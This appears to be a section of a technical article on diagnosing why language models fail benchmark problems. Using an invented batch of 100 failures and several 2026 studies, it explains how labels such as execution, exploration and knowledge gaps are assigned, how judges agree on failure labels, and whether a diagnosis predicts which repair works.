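The numbers in this example are invented. A trained model has failed 100 problems, with one attempt at each, and testers have found no fault in the grader or harness.

| Test | Budget per problem | Problems solved | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 200 attempts | 55 | Execution gap | High |
| Better elicitation | 200 attempts across four new set-ups | 12 | Execution gap | High |
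| Earlier checkpoint | 400 attempts, half with the new set-ups | 10 | Exploration gap | High |
| Supplied fact | 20 attempts with the fact, 20 with an unrelated one | 14 | Knowledge gap | Moderate |
| None of these | Also 20 attempts each with a plan, intermediate answers and unrelated versions of both | 9 | Unclassified | None |

The whole procedure takes at most about 44,000 attempts, and fewer if testers stop sampling a problem once they have a sound solution. But they may want to finish the 200 attempts at step 2, because the success rate affects the choice of repair.

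The label for the 12 problems solved by better elicitation is reliable, but the extra attempts alone may have solved some of them. Testers should run the old and new set-ups side by side before making the change permanent.

The testers diagnosed an exploration gap only if the earlier checkpoint succeeded at least seven times in 400 attempts and the trained model failed all 400 of its own. With that threshold, they would expect fewer than one false loss in the whole batch.

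For a knowledge gap, they required at least five successes in 20 attempts with the fact and none with the unrelated fact. A model with a 1.5% success rate, about the highest rate still plausible after 200 failures, would succeed five or more times by luck only about once in 100,000 such sets of 20 attempts, so the fact almost certainly helped. Confidence in the knowledge-gap label is only moderate because the model may have stored the fact but been unable to recall it.

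Faulty problems tend to collect in the unclassified group, because the model fails them in every test. If the first check missed three wrong answer keys, those problems would make up only 3% of the batch but a third of the nine unclassified problems. Testers should therefore check these nine again before concluding that the model can't solve them.

### How the order changes the labels

Suppose supplying a fact would also have solved six of the ten problems that the earlier checkpoint solved. The 33 problems left after elicitation then divide as follows.

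| | Supplied fact works | Supplied fact doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint solves it | 6 | 4 |
| Earlier checkpoint doesn't solve it | 14 | 9 |

Testers who sample the earlier checkpoint first report 10 exploration gaps and 14 knowledge gaps, while testers who supply facts first report 4 exploration gaps and 20 knowledge gaps for the same model and problems. Supplying facts before repeated sampling could distort the results even more, because with the facts the model might also solve many of the 55 problems it can sometimes solve unaided.

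The best solution is to run both tests on all 33 problems and publish all four numbers. *The Missing Primitive* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses such a table for mathematics. For each problem a model failed, it records whether the model could identify the key idea by itself and whether it could solve the problem when given that idea. The order of the tests didn't affect the labels because the researchers ran both on every problem.

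Some researchers order the errors instead of the tests. In *Doctor-RAG*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) study agents that answer questions by searching documents. They first check whether an answer is right but badly formatted. If it isn't, they check whether the agent had found enough evidence, and if several errors remain, they label the failure by the earliest one. This makes sense for an agent, because a bad search can cause every later mistake. But the result still depends on how the repair is tested. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) notes that a repair test can either keep the evidence an agent gathered after the suspected error or have the agent gather it again, and that each choice can hide different kinds of faults.

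### Recording mixed causes

Testers should keep the number of successes and attempts for every test and treat the label as a summary. For the six problems in the overlap, they would record "exploration gap; supplied fact also works" so that a developer can choose the cheaper repair.

Some problems need two repairs together, unlike those that either repair would fix alone. If a model lacks a formula and also runs out of tokens, supplying the formula or raising the token limit alone won't fix the problem, so it ends up unclassified. Jin and colleagues found a similar effect on a question-answering benchmark with search. Adding only written instructions to Qwen3.5-9B lowered its score from 25.9% to 24.0%, and using only a harness that returned error messages raised it to 26.8%. With both, it scored 34.9%. Such cases made up about 2% of their matched comparisons, so testers could reserve combined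 repairs for problems left unclassified.

*UniACE* (2026) allows several labels for one failed run, so its percentages are shares of all labels, not of failed runs. For example, if 100 failed runs receive 130 labels and 39 of those labels are "execution gap", the reported share is 30%, although 39% of the failed runs have that label.

### Which repair to use

| Result | Repair | Finding that would show the diagnosis was wrong |
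|---|---|---|
| A fair grader or working harness passes the attempt | Correct the test | Fresh attempts still fail |
| Some default attempts succeed | Vote if the right answer is the most common one; otherwise use a verifier or train for reliability | The successes turn out to be lucky guesses |
| Better elicitation works | Make the change permanent | The new prompt or examples contained the missing fact |
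| Only the earlier checkpoint succeeds | Divide attempts between the checkpoints, or put the old solutions back into training | The trained model succeeds at a similar rate in fresh samples |
| Only a supplied fact works | Add retrieval, or train on the missing material | The model can state the fact when asked in another way |
| Only a plan or intermediate answers work | Train the model to plan or to do the difficult step | Unrelated help works equally well |
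| Nothing works | Recheck the problem, then try combined repairs or a stronger model | None, because there is no diagnosis yet |

For agents, the repair also depends on whether the mistake produces an error message. Jin and colleagues tested a harness that returned errors to Qwen3.5-9B and allowed up to three retries. On SQuAD, it fixed 77% of failures that left a visible sign of error and 1% of those that did not. On another benchmark, the agent made payments without meeting a required condition, and the software raised no error, so the harness couldn't help. Written instructions that added the missing check raised the score by 13 points.

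Testers should also rerun problems the model solved before the repair, because the repair can make it fail them. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written proofs, the model solved some problems it had failed before, but its overall accuracy on their benchmark fell from 38.5% to 32.4%.

### What testers can do with limited access

Testers who can only see a model's outputs can't test an earlier checkpoint and usually can't do the light training, but they can run every other step. In the invented batch, six of the ten exploration gaps would then look like knowledge gaps and the other four would go unclassified. The totals would be 20 knowledge gaps, 13 unclassified problems and no exploration gaps.

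Outputs can still show which problems the same models tend to fail. Saban grouped benchmark problems by which of 18 models failed them, then used the groups to choose 50 problems for testing a new model. The resulting ranking of the new model's weaknesses correlated at 0.81 with its full results, compared with 0.34 for 50 random problems. The groups can suggest where to look for a shared cause, but they don't identify it.

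With access to the weights, testers can also lightly train the model, read its token probabilities and experiment on its activations. These methods can help show whether the model stores a fact it can't retrieve. They don't show what the model could do before post-training, unless its developer has also released the base model.

Testers who have the training checkpoints can run the whole procedure and find out when a solution disappeared. If there are 15 checkpoints between one that solves a problem and one that fails it, they can locate the loss by testing four of them, halving the range each time. This works only if the ability disappeared once and did not return.

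### Do judges agree on failure labels?

Many researchers label failures by reading the record of a run instead of testing repairs. They usually measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. When Jin and colleagues had a second model relabel failures on research-level mathematics questions, the two models agreed on 73% of them, but kappa was only 0.08 because both tended to choose "reasoning error".

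Annotators agree more after training. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), early agreement was about 0.3 to 0.4, but two people later reached 0.61 to 0.79 in a blind check. Three experts reached 0.85 in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), though only in their fifth round, and the paper reports less confidence in labels that require judging the agent's thinking. Annotators in *Failure as a Process* (2026) reached 0.78 to 0.94, but they started from a model's draft, which may have drawn them towards the same answers. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) used 18 separate labels and found a kappa of 0.66 between two rounds of human annotation and 0.51 for a model judge.

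These figures show that people can apply a set of labels fairly consistently, but not that the labels identify the cause. Disagreement may also matter less than it seems if both labels lead to the same repair. In one group of failures that Jin and colleagues studied, kappa for the exact cause was 0.33, but in 51 of the 63 cases that could be judged, the two labels called for the same kind of repair.

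### Does a diagnosis predict which repair works?

Jin and colleagues give the most direct evidence. Before looking at the results of any repair, they labelled each failure and decided which repair each label called for. They then compared the matched repair with the others on every failure. For execution failures, such as faulty tool calls and badly formatted answers, the matched repair was the harness with error messages and retries, which succeeded 9.6 percentage points more often than the average of the other repairs. For missing facts and refusals to answer, it was a stronger model, which succeeded 64.5 points more often. For broken procedures, it was a set of written instructions, and its advantage of 3.8 points could easily be due to chance.

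The 64.5-point result comes only from SimpleQA, where a simple rule labelled almost every wrong answer as a missing fact. It mainly shows that a stronger model knows more facts. The stronger model was also the best repair for execution failures, fixing 48% of them. The diagnosis was more useful for choosing among repairs that kept the same model, where the harness fixed 34% of execution failures and the next best repair fixed 18%.

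A system that predicted the type of failure and picked a repair separately for each task scored 40.1%, while one fixed set-up scored 45.3%. Choosing for a whole benchmark worked better. Jin and colleagues tried a small model and a stronger one on 20 tasks from each benchmark, then used whichever did better. This scored 57.4%, compared with 53.5% for always using the stronger model, and cost 36% less. A developer with a large batch of failures could similarly try each likely repair on a small sample before applying the best one to the rest.

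Xing and colleagues tested whether a diagnosis predicts the effect of training. They gave a model the key idea in 294 failures where it could not find the idea by itself, and it then solved half of the problems. Fine-tuning repaired 20% of the failures in that half and 7% of the others. But they counted any wrong answer that became right as a repair, and the first group may have contained easier problems that the model would sometimes have solved on a second try without fine-tuning.

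Jiao and colleagues' method repaired 22.1% of failures when its diagnosis agreed with a reference label and 10.5% when it did not. Simply rerunning the agents repaired 7 to 17%, depending on the agent and model, so a wrong diagnosis was about as useful as none. But the reference labels came from another model, and failures that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair.

Diagnoses learned from the effects of repairs look more promising. *DAAF* (2026) trained a system to predict the effect of replacing a particular part of an agent. The repairs it chose fixed 63% of failures, compared with 36% for repairs chosen by a language model that had read the run, and 12% for rerunning the unchanged agent.

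In other cases, diagnosis adds little. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used diagnosis to limit the repairs an agent could try on simulated household tasks. The agent did about as well as one whose sequence of repairs came from the full list, so the main benefit was a smaller search. A repair can also work when the diagnosis behind it is wrong. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), language models acting as maths tutors succeeded in 74.1% of dialogues when given the right diagnosis of a student's misconception and 77.7% when given a deliberately wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance.

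When a diagnosis is uncertain, a general repair may be safer. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) uses fixed rules to classify errors in mathematical reasoning, but the rules recognised only 38% of misread questions and 43% of calculation errors. Its system therefore makes an ordinary second attempt when confidence in the diagnosis is low.

### The experiment that is still needed

None of these studies tests knowledge, execution and exploration gaps against a repair designed for each. Such an experiment could start with 150 failures of each kind, labelled before anyone tries a repair. Researchers would make three copies of the model and give the first retrieval, the second a verifier with repeated sampling, and the third further training on solutions from an earlier checkpoint. Every copy would attempt all 450 problems with the same amount of compute. The diagnosis would have predicted retrieval's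 effect if retrieval fixed 60% of knowledge gaps and 10% of the other failures, but would have been unnecessary if retrieval fixed 60% of every group. With 150 failures per group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference if a repair worked on 40% of one group and 25% of another.

The repair must also differ from the test that produced the label. If testers call a failure a knowledge gap because adding a fact to the prompt solved it, adding the same fact again will work. Retrieval would have to find the fact by itself, and training on old solutions would have to help with new problems of the same kind.

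The experiment also needs a fourth copy with no repair. Researchers select problems that the model has just failed, and the model will solve some of these on the next run even without a repair. *AskALCF* (2026), a study of a support assistant for supercomputer users, reran an unchanged system and found that about a quarter of its individual responses changed. It therefore compares the repaired system with a fresh run of the old one.

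In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) make this comparison for agents at a single step. They restore the agent's environment to the moment before a suspected mistake, replace one action and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action and subtract that success rate from the first. On 62 failures from which agents rarely recovered on their own, the best diagnosing model's replacements raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. A successful replacement shows only that the agent could still recover at that step, and the first mistake may have come earlier.

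If the repair is a message, the comparison also needs a message with no useful guidance, just as the tests with hints did. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, includes such a message in every matched set of runs.
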